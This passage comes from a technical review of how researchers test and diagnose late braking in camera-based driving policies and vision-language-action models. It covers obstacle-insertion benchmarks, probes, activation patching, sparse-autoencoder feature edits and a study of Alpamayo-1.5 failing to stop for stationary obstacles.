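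The group also tried an edit that should not affect the plan, darkening and tinting the image to resemble night. Removing the pedestrian from a second set of scenes, taken from nuScenes, moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as this edit did. Three policies planned to go faster in the dark, one of them by 37 per cent, though a careful driver might slow down. An engineer who inserts a van should therefore also try an edit that calls for no reaction, to see how much the plan moves for reasons unrelated to the obstacle.

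A low collision rate does not show that a policy responded to the pedestrian. DiffusionDrive, one of the six policies, planned to travel half as far as the human driver, and at 8 metres per second it hit the pedestrian in 7.6 per cent of cases. SimLingo planned to travel more than twice as far as the human and hit the pedestrian in 40.5 per cent. Removing the pedestrian from the images changed these rates by less than 4 percentage points, so DiffusionDrive avoided most collisions because it planned short paths, whether or not the pedestrian was in the images.

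In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) used image-editing software to add obstacles, damaged road surfaces and other hazards to nuScenes scenes, and kept 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. All seven planners tested drove into the hazard area in more than 78 per cent of the edited scenes. Impromptu VLA's plans changed the most, by 2.2 metres on average, but ST-P3, whose plans changed by an average of 1.57 metres, had the lowest rate of unsafe plans.

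Luo and colleagues applied their safety measures only to the plans made for the edited scenes. If a planner enters the hazard area in 80 per cent of them, it may have reacted to none of the hazards, or it may have avoided a fifth of the collisions it would otherwise have had. To distinguish these cases, a test must also check whether the plan for the unedited scene would have hit the hazard.

### Obstacles on the car's own path

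In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis and colleagues make that comparison using 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from NVIDIA's collection, all with the car travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. They inserted one object at a time into each scene: a pedestrian crossing the road, a pedestrian standing in the lane or a stationary car. They placed the object where the recorded car's front bumper would be 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later, so a car that drove on as recorded would hit it.

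The group rendered a 3D model of each object using each camera's calibration and added it to the driving model's current and past frames. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed. A separate detector found the object in 99.3 per cent of the edited front images, so if the driving model doesn't react, poor rendering is unlikely to be the reason.

The group tested four vision-language-action models (Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive) and two *world-action models* (DriveWAM and SimWAM), which build on networks that generate video. Each model planned once for the original scene and once for the edited one, and the group checked both plans against the inserted object. The plan for the original scene shows what would have happened if the model had ignored the object.

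A plan counted as safe if it caused no collision in its first four seconds and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stayed on the drivable area. Because a model can brake and still hit something, Theodoridis and colleagues also measured *contact speed*, the speed of the model's car at the first collision, for pairs in which both plans collided. The table gives the results for the stationary car placed two seconds ahead.

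| Model and scenes | Safe plans, car not shown | Safe plans, car shown | Change in contact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | 3.7% | 32.5% | −7.3 km/h |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | 10.2% | 32.6% | −4.2 km/h |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | 0.5% | 3.8% | −0.7 km/h |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | 0.1% | 2.0% | −1.1 km/h |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | 0.2% | 5.8% | −0.8 km/h |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | 0.1% | 2.4% | −0.8 km/h |
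| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 1.7% | 27.4% | −8.5 km/h |
| Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA | 2.0% | 27.2% | −7.0 km/h |

Avoiding these collisions did not require extreme braking. A car two seconds from a stationary obstacle can stop in time by losing a quarter of its initial speed each second, which at 40 km/h is a deceleration of 2.8 metres per second squared. Some collisions were unavoidable even at 8 metres per second squared, but only when the object was half a second away, and excluding them hardly changed the results.

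Alpamayo 1.5 achieved the best result in the test, with 38 per cent of its plans safe when a pedestrian stood two seconds ahead in the NVIDIA scenes. By contrast, inserting a crossing pedestrian moved 34.9 per cent of AutoVLA's plans by less than 5 centimetres on average.

The Alpamayo models reacted far more than Yang and colleagues' results for Alpamayo-1.5 suggest. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues gave the model false speeds while several camera frames showed that the car was standing still. They also used only 2.5 seconds of each plan, and their pedestrians were not always directly in the car's path. The Alpamayo results on NAVSIM in *ReactBench-AD* also call for some caution, because the models received images from fewer cameras than usual, with frames half a second apart instead of a tenth of a second.

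Theodoridis and colleagues compared versions of two models saved at successive stages of training, using scenes in which the car was travelling below 20 km/h and the object was two seconds away. After ReCogDrive's language model had trained on driving tasks, showing the model the stationary car raised its share of safe plans by 10.4 percentage points. That gain fell to 4.9 points after the model had learned to imitate human paths, and to 3.3 after a final stage that rewarded good benchmark scores. Its score for ordinary driving rose at every stage. The larger fall in the gain coincided with a change in the part of the network that produces the path, so the training data may not be the only cause. SimWAM's gain also fell in its final stage, from 6.1 points to 4.1.

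### Cars the models seldom called stationary

The explanations that the Alpamayo models generate before each plan hint at how the models interpreted the inserted object. In the NVIDIA scenes, inserting a pedestrian usually changed the text to an instruction to slow down or stop. With the inserted car, Alpamayo 1.5's text was most often an instruction to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The text described the car as stationary in only 33 per cent of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 24 per cent for Alpamayo 2. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that training may have biased the models towards treating vehicles ahead as moving.

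Such a mistake could explain the weak braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary car 20 metres ahead. To stop with no margin, it needs to decelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the policy estimates that the other car is moving away at 5 metres per second, the formula gives only 0.63. The policy could make this error even if its estimates of distance and ego speed were both right.

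The models could have estimated that speed from their images. In the NVIDIA scenes, their frames cover 0.3 seconds, during which the approaching car moves 3 metres. In that time, the image of the stationary car would grow by 15 per cent, and the image of a car rolling at 5 metres per second would grow by about 7.5 per cent.

The text is still weak evidence of a speed error. A model that writes "keep distance to the vehicle ahead" hasn't stated a speed, and omitting the word "stationary" doesn't mean that the model estimated that the car was moving. Alpamayo 2 called the car stationary less often than Alpamayo 1.5, yet seeing the car improved its safety almost as much, by 25.2 percentage points against 25.7. The two models also recognised that the pedestrian was standing in the lane at similar rates, 56 and 60 per cent, but Alpamayo 1.5 slowed down much more. In the last half-second of its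 plans, it was 13.0 km/h slower than without the pedestrian, against 7.7 km/h for Alpamayo 2.

The text also had only a limited effect on the plans. Theodoridis and colleagues replaced the explanation with an instruction to come to a full stop immediately because of the obstacle. With the object two seconds away, this raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half still ended in a collision. Replacing Alpamayo 2's text with any of five fixed instructions changed its share of collision-free plans by at most 2.6 points. Correcting the word for the car's motion would therefore probably not have fixed the braking, even if the word reflected a real error.

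A better test would insert the same car twice at the same distance, once stationary and once rolling at 5 metres per second. If the two plans are the same and suit the rolling car, the policy's estimate of the stationary car's speed is probably wrong. If the plans differ but both brake too little, the policy is responding to the difference in motion and the error has another cause. A probe for the other vehicle's speed, like those fitted by Winter and colleagues, could then show whether the activations separate the two cases.

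### Braking after a short retraining

Theodoridis and colleagues also tried to teach ReCogDrive to brake. They inserted obstacles into 1,957 training scenes and calculated a target path for each that stopped a metre short of the obstacle, with deceleration capped at 8 metres per second squared. To keep the model from braking at any sign of editing, they added an equal number of scenes with the same kinds of objects off the car's path and used the recorded human driving as the target. Unedited scenes made up the remaining third of each training round.

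The group retrained only the part of the network that produces the path and left the part that processes images and text unchanged. After 276 training steps, seeing the obstacle raised the share of safe plans by 41.4 percentage points, up from 0.5 before retraining. The score for ordinary driving fell from 86.2 to 86.0. With animals in the road, which the retraining had not included, the gain was 28.1 points, up from 0.1.

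Another test used 308 real scenes in which the car was nearly stopped behind a stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres away. The group left the images unchanged and altered only the motion data supplied to the model, giving the car a steady approach speed and a past path to match. ReCogDrive sees a single frame, so nothing in its images contradicted the false speed. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8 per cent before retraining to 54.2 per cent after. This improvement on unedited images makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned to spot inserted objects.

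This is good evidence that the unchanged part of ReCogDrive already supplied usable information about the obstacle. It suggests a use failure but doesn't prove one, because the retrained part could have learned to work out distance from image features that the original never used for that, as a flexible probe can. The group also didn't measure what distance or speed either version estimated.

### What an unchanged plan leaves open

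If a policy receives several frames, changing its speed input creates a conflict that changing the obstacle does not, because the frames also show how fast the car is moving. If the plan stays the same, the policy may have relied on the images, or it may ignore speed altogether. A changed plan shows that the policy uses the speed input, but not how well it would estimate speed without it.

An engineer can avoid this problem in two ways. The first is to test policies that take a single frame as input, as Theodoridis and colleagues did with their real scenes, although such policies can't estimate another vehicle's motion from the image. The second is to render the approach again in a simulator at the new speed, so that the images, the supplied speed and the past positions all agree. This tests the response to speed as a whole, but doesn't show whether the policy got the speed from the images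 or from the supplied number.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the contradiction doesn't always matter much. At the true recorded speeds, 53 of their cases required a reaction, and the policies avoided the pedestrian in one of them, again 1.9 per cent. But with only one success, the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

The obstacle tests are open-loop, so they can't show whether a policy that barely reacts at first would brake properly in its next plan. They also cover short distances. At 40 km/h, a car travels 22 metres in two seconds, about half the distance at which the car in the earlier examples should start a comfortable stop.

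Even in a closed loop with consistent images, a weak reaction could fit any of the four explanations for the late brake. Varying the van's distance and speed can narrow them down, as in the table of planned distances. But if the plan doesn't change at all, the policy may have either never detected the van or detected it and ignored it. To tell which, researchers need to know what the activations contained during the same approach. Cercola and colleagues therefore combined matched CARLA scenes with measurements inside Alpamayo-1.5.

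## Changing the model's activations and measuring the plan

A probe can show that a policy's activations contain the right distance to the van, but not that the plan depends on it. To test that, an engineer can change the activations partway through the network, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the new plan with the original one. If h is the list of activations at the chosen layer and f stands for all the later layers, the comparison is between

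original plan = f(h) and edited plan = f(h′)

The images and the speed input stay the same, so any difference in the plan comes from the edit. Finding an edit that changes only the distance estimate is hard.

### Adding a probe's direction

A linear probe estimates distance as w · h + b. The smallest edit that raises the probe's estimate by Δ metres is

h′ = h + Δ · w / (w · w)

If the probe reads 55 metres when the van is 45 metres away, the engineer sets Δ to −10 and checks whether the policy brakes harder. To test the speed estimate, the engineer does the same with a speed probe's weights, for instance raising the estimate from 18 metres per second to the true 20.

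The two edits can interfere. Suppose the distance and speed probes rely on some of the same activations, so that lowering the distance estimate by 1 metre also lowers the speed estimate by 0.2 metres per second. Correcting the distance from 55 metres to 45 then lowers the speed estimate from 18 metres per second to 16. If the policy brakes by the earlier formula with a 5-metre margin, its braking changes from 3.24 to 3.20 metres per second squared. The engineer would see almost no change and might conclude that the policy ignores distance, although it was using a distance estimate 10 metres too long.

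To prevent this, the engineer can remove the shared part from the distance direction. With w_d for the distance probe's weights and w_v for the speed probe's,

u = w_d − [(w_d · w_v) / (w_v · w_v)] · w_v

h′ = h + Δ · u / (w_d · u)

This edit changes the distance estimate by Δ and leaves the speed estimate at 18. The same policy would now brake at 4.05 metres per second squared, making the effect of the distance error visible.

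A direction that measures a quantity well can still be a poor choice for changing it. Suppose one activation holds distance plus the brightness of the scene, and another holds brightness alone. The best probe for distance subtracts the second from the first. Adding its direction raises the first and lowers the second, so the later layers receive a longer distance and a darker scene. Yang and colleagues found that darkening an image can change a plan by itself, so the engineer could mistake an effect of brightness for one of distance.

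*Control vectors* reduce this problem, because researchers build them from differences between activations that the network itself produced. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, built them for three networks that predict where road users will go next. They sorted the road users into speed classes, subtracted the activations for slow examples from those for fast ones, and extracted the main direction v in which these differences vary. Adding it with strength τ pushes a prediction towards higher speed:

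h′ = h + τ · v

Taş and Wagner built a separate vector for the change from decelerating to accelerating. They report that the edited predictions remained physically feasible. However, their networks receive each road user's past positions, speeds and accelerations as numbers, together with map data, so the experiment does not test whether a model can estimate speed from images. A speed vector can also include anything else that tends to differ between slow and fast examples, such as the type of road.

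An engineer could use such a vector to test whether a camera-based policy mistakes the stationary van for a moving one, by shifting the activations for the van towards "slow" and checking whether the policy brakes harder.

### Swapping in activations from another run

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. The engineer runs the policy on a matched pair, such as the van at 45 metres (run A) and at 30 metres (run B), with the same ego speed in both. They then repeat run A, but replace a chosen group of activations with their values from run B:

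h′ = h_B inside the group, h_A everywhere else

share of the effect = (plan after the swap − plan A) / (plan B − plan A)

At 15 metres per second, a policy that brakes by the formula plans to travel 37.5 metres in four seconds when the van is 45 metres away, and 25 metres when it is 30 metres away. If the swap shortens the plan from 37.5 to 27.5 metres, the group accounts for 80 per cent of the effect of distance. To test speed, the engineer keeps the van at 45 metres and uses two runs at different speeds.

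Replacing a whole layer would usually just reproduce run B, so the choice of group matters. The engineer might swap only the activations for the parts of the image that show the van. The van is 44 pixels wide at 45 metres and 67 at 30, so the group should include every part of the image that the van covers in either run. Another option is to swap only what the distance probe reads:

h′ = h_A + [w · (h_B − h_A)] · w / (w · w)

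This edit again adds the probe's direction, but a second run sets the size of the edit, so the engineer doesn't have to guess how large a realistic change would be.

Patching can also help locate a fault. The engineer takes two approaches to the van at the same distance and speed, one where the policy braked in time and one where it braked late, and copies activations from the first into the second, one layer at a time. If copying the van's activations at some layer makes the policy brake in time, the layers up to that point had already lost or distorted something the plan needed. If copying them doesn't help at any layer, the fault is elsewhere, perhaps in how the policy uses its speed input.

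According to Theodoridis and colleagues, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) patched activations between paired images to study how BLIP and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about images, combine images with text.

### Raising or zeroing one learned feature

With a probe, the engineer has to decide in advance which quantity to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns its own set of features from the policy's activations. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few active features, and then reconstructs the activations from them:

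z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc · h)) and ĥ = W_dec · z

W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. Researchers then work out what each feature represents, usually by looking at the scenes where it is most active.

To edit feature i, the engineer changes its value and lets the autoencoder turn the edited features back into activations:

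raise: z_i′ = max(0, z_i + α · s_i)

zero: z_i′ = 0

Here s_i is a typical size of the feature's activation and α is the strength of the edit. The engineer could test distance by raising a feature that is active for vehicles close ahead, and speed by raising or zeroing a feature that varies with ego speed.

The reconstruction is never exact, so inserting the autoencoder can change the plan before anyone edits a feature. The engineer should therefore compare the edited plan with one made with the unedited autoencoder in place. Alternatively, they can add only the difference that the edit makes:

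h′ = h + W_dec · (z′ − z)

### Correcting where another vehicle will go

Jeon and colleagues added probe directions to the activations of three policies. The first learned by imitating recorded drivers and the second by trial and error in a simulator. The third, SMART, predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. All three receive lists of objects rather than images, so they cannot make errors in estimating distance from an image. The first two also receive the speed of every vehicle as a number.

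The probes in this study predict which cell of an 8 × 8 grid around the car a vehicle will occupy one, two, three and four seconds later, not its distance in metres. Each cell is 12.5 metres square, and the grid reaches 50 metres in each direction. A van at 38 metres and one at 49 metres fall into the same cell, although a car travelling at 15 metres per second has to brake a third harder for the nearer one.

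The timing of the signal matters for late braking. The imitation policy's signal for a vehicle the car was about to hit became clear only in the last second (10 steps) before impact. At 15 metres per second, that leaves barely enough road to stop under full braking. The policy that learned by trial and error showed a similar pattern, but there were far fewer collisions to analyse.

For the edits, Jeon and colleagues took the activations g for one surrounding vehicle at an early layer and added the average of the probe directions for a new position at n future times:

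g′ = g + (α / n) · Σ w_s

They then used a second probe, at a later layer, to read where the policy planned to take its own car. In some cases they changed the vehicle's predicted position, for example to a point on the car's path, to see whether the plan adapted. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The table shows how often the plan changed successfully.

| Policy | All cases | Prediction altered | Wrong prediction corrected |
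|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 36 of 59 | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Trial and error | 37 of 58 | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 40 of 64 | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The cases in the last column come closest to repairing a late brake, but there are only 34 of them, of which 20 succeeded. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of little more than half. Altered predictions that called for slowing down worked in 4 of 5 cases for the imitation policy, 9 of 16 for the trial-and-error policy and 8 of 9 for SMART. The imitation policy sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have.

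These results suggest that the policies use their predictions of other vehicles when they plan. However, the experiments measured a plan decoded by a probe, not the path the car drove, so the actual command may have changed less or not at all. The probes for other vehicles were also poor. In the imitation policy, their F1 score was below 10 per cent, compared with more than 50 per cent for the probe for the car's own plan.

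As a control, Jeon and colleagues also added the direction for a randomly chosen position. In some examples this left the plan unchanged, and in one it made the plan zigzag. They give no counts for this control, so it's unclear how many of the 20 successful corrections depended on choosing the right position.

The edits also don't separate distance from speed, because a vehicle's future position depends on both. A refined version could separate them by treating the four times individually. Suppose the policy estimates that the standing van is 10 metres farther away than it is. It would then predict that the van is 55 metres from the car's current position at all four times. If the policy instead estimates the distance correctly but the van's speed as 10 metres per second, the predictions would be 55, 65, 75 and 85 metres. Moving all four positions closer by the same amount would correct the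 distance error, while correcting the speed error would require moving the later positions more. The grid would have to extend well beyond 50 metres to cover these positions.

### Speed features in a single-camera planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a camera-based planner. The planner receives the front image, the ego history and a route instruction (straight, left or right). The history and route set the starting values of one list of 384 activations, and four blocks of layers then add information from the image. The network uses the final list to propose 50 paths and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. It also produces a depth map, but only as a side output.

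The autoencoder for the last block has 384 features, with at most 24 active at a time. Gagvani and colleagues linked features that tend to be active in the same scenes and found four groups. One group of 64 features was most active when the car was stopped or moving slowly straight ahead. In the 50 scenes that activated it most, speed averaged 1.04 standard deviations below the mean. Another group of 34 features matched fast driving straight ahead, with speed 0.98 standard deviations above the mean. The other two groups matched slow left and right turns.

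The planner receives its speed as a number, along with a single image, which contains no motion. The features in the fast and slow groups could therefore be copies of that number, perhaps influenced by the type of road in the image, rather than the planner's own estimate of its speed.

To see how far the features depend on each input, the group ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with all three routes and with two ego histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at 5.96 metres per second. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

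| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Ego history alone | 24.0% |
| Route alone | 26.1% |
| Ego history and route in combination | 16.9% |
| Combinations that include the image | 18.5% |

About two-thirds of the variation was therefore unrelated to the image. The exact shares depend on the inputs the group chose, and ego history's share might have been larger if the test had included higher speeds.

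If a policy receives several frames, an engineer can check whether a speed feature is copied from the speed input by changing the supplied speed and leaving the images alone. The feature is a copy if it follows the supplied speed and an estimate if it follows the images. Editing a copied feature can still show how strongly braking depends on the speed input, but not whether the policy judges speed well from video.

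Gagvani and colleagues next raised features one at a time and measured the planned braking. Feature 137 had the largest effect. At the highest strength it increased braking by 0.7 standard deviations, and the direction was the same in all 64 scenes tested. The feature belongs to the group for fast driving, which would fit a planner that brakes harder when its speed estimate rises, as the braking formula requires. But it could equally represent something else common in fast scenes, such as slower traffic ahead.

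This planner's network outputs accelerations and turning rates, and a fixed calculation applies them step by step, starting from the measured speed. Editing a speed feature therefore changes the planned accelerations but not the plan's starting speed, which complicates any test of speed. Suppose a planner of this kind brakes by the formula at 15 metres per second with the van 45 metres ahead, so that it plans to travel 37.5 metres in four seconds. If an engineer raises the speed to 18 only in the activations, the planner brakes harder and the planned distance falls to 27.8 metres. If the engineer raises the speed input to 18 instead, the plan also starts faster and the distance rises to 39.6 metres. Planned braking rises by the same amount in both cases, so it is a better measure here than planned distance.

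The group also tested whether features that respond to something in the image have the expected effect on braking. They used image-editing software to turn green traffic lights red and to add stop signs and pedestrians, then recorded how each feature changed. If a feature becomes more active when the light turns red, raising its activation should increase braking. The change in the feature and its effect on braking had the same sign in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the image accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking.

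A feature's behaviour in ordinary driving was also an unreliable guide to the effect of raising it. For 270 features, the group compared the correlation between activity and braking in unedited scenes with the change in braking when they raised the feature. The signs matched in 56.7 per cent of cases. Some features that are active when the car brakes reduce braking when raised, so a label based on typical scenes can be misleading.

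None of the image edits changed the distance to an obstacle, and all the tests were open-loop. The study shows that single features can change a camera-based planner's braking, but it doesn't identify one that represents the distance to a vehicle ahead.

### Features for a car ahead

Motzkus and Bernhard came closer to such a feature in *Driving the Wrong Way*. They studied two camera-based planners, GTRS and iPad, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, such as progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. The autoencoder sits just before these outputs and processes one list of activations for each candidate path.

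In GTRS, several features were active when there was a car ahead, and they differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. If a feature for close cars also depends on the car's type and colour, raising it to test the effect of distance may change the planner's representation of what the object is as well as how far away it is.

To measure a feature's influence, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced its value with its average over the dataset and recorded how much each scoring output changed:

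influence = average of |f(z) − f(z with z_i set to its average)|

The car-ahead features influenced every scoring output, including the one for traffic lights. The planner probably learned to associate a close car ahead with traffic lights because such a car is often in a queue at a junction. For candidate paths that would hit the car ahead, the features had a much stronger influence on the outputs for collisions and time to collision, as they should.

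The influence formula uses absolute values, so it gives the size of an effect but not its direction. Even if an engineer raised a close-car feature and saw more braking, the change might have come through the traffic-light output. To attribute the extra braking to distance, they would have to check which outputs changed the ranking of the paths.

Speed is easier to find in these planners because they receive it as an input. Motzkus and Bernhard fitted probes to the autoencoder's features and combined the results for velocity, acceleration and driving command into one score. The version with 256 features scored 0.91. They don't report speed separately, but their scoring formula implies that the R² for velocity and acceleration together was at least 0.82.

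The number of features also affects how to interpret an edit to "the speed feature". For each ego quantity, the researchers found the feature that correlated with it most strongly. These correlations averaged 0.85 with 256 features and 0.76 in one version with 1,024. The larger autoencoder seems to spread the same information over more features, so zeroing one of them may remove only part of the speed signal.

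The researchers then tried to improve GTRS by zeroing three features. They chose one because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it and also influenced several outputs. The table gives scores on the NAVSIM benchmark, where higher is better.

| Measure | Unedited autoencoder | Three features zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
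| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524 overall, so the improvement over it is 0.069 rather than 0.096. The collision scores rose, but progress fell by a tenth of the scale. A planner that drives a shorter distance tends to hit fewer things whether or not it estimates distance better, as happened with DiffusionDrive's short paths in the pedestrian tests. The researchers did not identify the three features as representing distance or speed, so the gain doesn't show that the planner misestimated either.

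### Edits that change more than one thing

The two probes that rely on the same activations are an example of *entanglement*, in which changing one quantity also changes another. A network can represent more features than it has activations by letting their directions overlap, so some entanglement is likely in any policy. The correlation between distance and speed in ordinary traffic adds to the entanglement, because the network gains little by representing "close" and "slow" separately.

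Near the output, the network may already have combined distance and speed into a braking value, so editing a supposed distance feature there may simply change the planned braking. Both autoencoder studies examined activations just before the planner generates or scores its paths. Jeon and colleagues edited an earlier layer and read the plan later, which suits this purpose better. An engineer can begin at the first layer where probes read distance well. After each edit, they should use probes trained on other drives to read speed, the type of object and its position to the side.

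An edit can also produce activations that no real scene would cause. The later layers were never trained on such values, so their response may be no guide to normal driving. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a severe example from models that control robot arms. Without edits, the robots completed 71.4 per cent of their tasks on average. A strong, constant edit along a direction for speed cut this to 1.8 per cent. When a controller adjusted the strength of the edit during the task, success returned to between 72.5 and 76.1 per cent. In a driving policy, too strong an edit might cause hard braking only because the planner has stopped working properly.

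Many networks rescale their activations to a standard length between layers, which makes large edits more harmful. Suppose an edit is three times as long as the original activation vector and points in an unrelated direction. After rescaling, everything the network had computed about the scene shrinks to about a third of its normal size. The engineer should therefore keep edits about as large as the differences between real scenes, and increase them in small steps to see whether the plan changes gradually.

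Unusual scenes can disturb a policy in a similar way even when its activations are not edited. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles from recorded scenes, the policies drove off the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. The recordings contain few scenes with a single car. An engineer who zeroes every feature related to the van might likewise see a worse plan because an empty road is unfamiliar, rather than because the policy needed the van's distance.

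If an edit has no effect, the quantity may still matter. The car-ahead features in GTRS hold partly redundant information, so when an engineer zeroes one, the planner may use the others. A policy may also hold the distance in the activations for several parts of the image.

Making a model attend more to an obstacle doesn't necessarily make it brake. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes a method that increases the weight the model gives to a detected vehicle ahead, without changing the content of the activations at the chosen layer. The planned path tended to shift towards the side the vehicle was on. The paper doesn't claim that this improved the driving.

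### Correcting distance and speed separately

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no study that had corrected distance and speed separately inside a camera-based driving policy. Such a study may exist, and the methods for one are available. A simulator can supply the true values and the matched scenes, and the experiment could run as follows:

1. **Measure a real change.** Move the van from 60 metres to 45 in the images, with the car at 15 metres per second, and record how the distance probe and the plan change. A policy that brakes by the formula shortens its four-second plan by 6.1 metres.
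2. **Imitate it inside the network.** Return to the images with the van at 60 metres and edit the activations until the distance probe reads 45. If the edit is a good substitute for a real change, the plan should shorten by a similar amount and the speed probe's estimate should stay the same.
3. **Try random directions.** Repeat the edit with random directions of the same length. If these also shorten the plan by several metres, the result in the second step is not evidence about distance.
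4. **Do the same for speed.** Use approaches at two speeds, and make sure that the images, the ego history and the speed input agree in each.
5. **Correct the late approach.** Edit the distance estimate alone, then the speed estimate alone, then both, and compare the planned braking each time.

If a policy brakes by the formula, the last step should reproduce the decelerations calculated earlier for each combination of corrections. A real policy will not match them exactly. But if its braking barely changes after edits that passed the earlier checks, the distance and speed errors probably did not cause the late brake.

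When both estimates are already right, the engineer can exaggerate them instead of correcting them. For example, they could set the distance estimate to 20 metres when the van is 45 metres away. If the policy then brakes hard, the distance estimate does influence the plan, but too weakly at its true value. If the change has no effect, the engineer still has to find out whether the part of the network that produces the path can generate a stop at all, for example by steering the path directly during generation. Cercola and colleagues identify an inability to generate a stop as one of two kinds of use failure in their diagnosis of Alpamayo-1.5.

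## A full diagnosis of one model that fails to brake for a stopped obstacle

Cercola and colleagues applied several of these methods to NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, which often plans to drive into a stationary obstacle in its lane. They compared matched scenes, fitted probes, removed inputs one at a time and steered the path while the model was generating it. Their study comes closest to tracing a braking fault from the images to the plan, although it doesn't correct distance and speed separately.

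### The model and three questions about it

According to NVIDIA's model page, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), one part of the model, with 8.2 billion parameters, processes images and text, and another, with 2.3 billion, generates the path. The camera inputs and 6.4-second path follow the Alpamayo layout described earlier. The ego history consists of the car's last 16 positions and orientations, a tenth of a second apart. It doesn't list speed separately, but the distance between successive positions gives it. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists a larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out in August 2026, so the diagnosis doesn't cover the newest model in the family.

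Cercola and colleagues asked three questions:

- **Availability:** can a probe recover the hazard from the model's visual activations, before the network combines them with the car's own motion?
- **Sufficiency:** can the part that generates the path produce a safe plan if it receives the stopping constraint directly?
- **Authority:** does the plan change when the hazard changes and everything else stays the same?

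They write the last question as a difference between two sets of plans:

authority = D(plans with the hazard, plans without it), with the same ego history

D is any measure of how far apart the two sets are. In practice, the group used simpler measures, such as the change in planned distance. They call authority insufficient when the hazard changes the plan much less than another input does and the plan still hits the obstacle. If the hazard is available and a safe plan is possible but authority is insufficient, the model has what they call a *perception–action binding gap*, one of the two kinds of use failure described earlier.

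### Matched scenes and closed-loop replays

Most of the open-loop tests took place in CARLA. Each obstacle scene had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead, and a matching scene had the same site and ego history but no obstacle. The tests used 144 obstacle scenes at six sites and 91 at six new sites, which differed in layout and appearance. At the first six sites, the group tested each probe on a site that was not in the probe's training data.

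The path depends partly on random starting numbers, so the model generated six paths for each scene. A path failed if the area the car would cover overlapped the obstacle. Cercola and colleagues call this *footprint intrusion*.

For the closed-loop tests, the group used AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that its scenes are 3D reconstructions of real drives, made with NVIDIA's NuRec software. In the first test, the group moved a reconstructed vehicle into the car's lane, 40 metres ahead, and kept it stationary. They compared each run with one in the unedited scene. Both runs finished in 24 of the 27 scenes.

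A vehicle pasted into a new place might look wrong, so the second test used a vehicle that was already driving ahead in the recording. In one run it continued as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a position it had occupied in the recording. This gave 38 matched pairs in which only the lead vehicle's motion differed.

### Failures with an obstacle in plain view

At the first six sites, 58.1 per cent of the planned paths entered the obstacle's footprint. At the new sites, 65.0 per cent did.

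Repeated planning did not fix the problem. In the first closed-loop test, the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five when the group added the vehicle. The model crashed in 13 of the 18 scenes it had driven without a collision before the edit. When the vehicle was 8 to 24 metres ahead, the car could have stopped in time by decelerating at 0.35 to 1.4 metres per second squared, which is gentler than the comfortable stop in the earlier examples. Those figures imply that the car was travelling at no more than about 30 km/h.

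In the second test, the car hit the vehicle ahead in 16 of 38 runs when that vehicle stopped, and in none when it kept driving. In 24 of the scenes, the car could avoid the stopped vehicle only by braking. It hit the vehicle in 13 of them, although it slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the run in which the vehicle kept driving.

The obstacle was nevertheless easy to detect in the visual activations. A linear probe distinguished CARLA scenes that had an obstacle from those that didn't with an *AUC* of 0.998, meaning that it scores a random obstacle scene higher than a random obstacle-free scene 99.8 per cent of the time. Yet the plan entered the footprint in every scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away.

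The scenes at 12 metres are better evidence of a fault than those at 8. At 8 metres, most plans braked almost to a stop but still touched the obstacle, and some of these contacts were unavoidable. Later experiments showed that the same model could stop in time in every 12-metre scene at the first six sites.

The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of distances. The 144 scenes match six sites, six kinds of obstacle and four distances (8, 12, 20 and 30 metres), which would put half of them at 8 and 12 metres. If every plan failed at those distances, about 16 per cent failed at 20 and 30 metres. That lower rate wouldn't show that the model brakes well for distant obstacles, because a car that holds 4 metres per second travels about 26 metres in 6.4 seconds and wouldn't reach an obstacle 30 metres away in that time.

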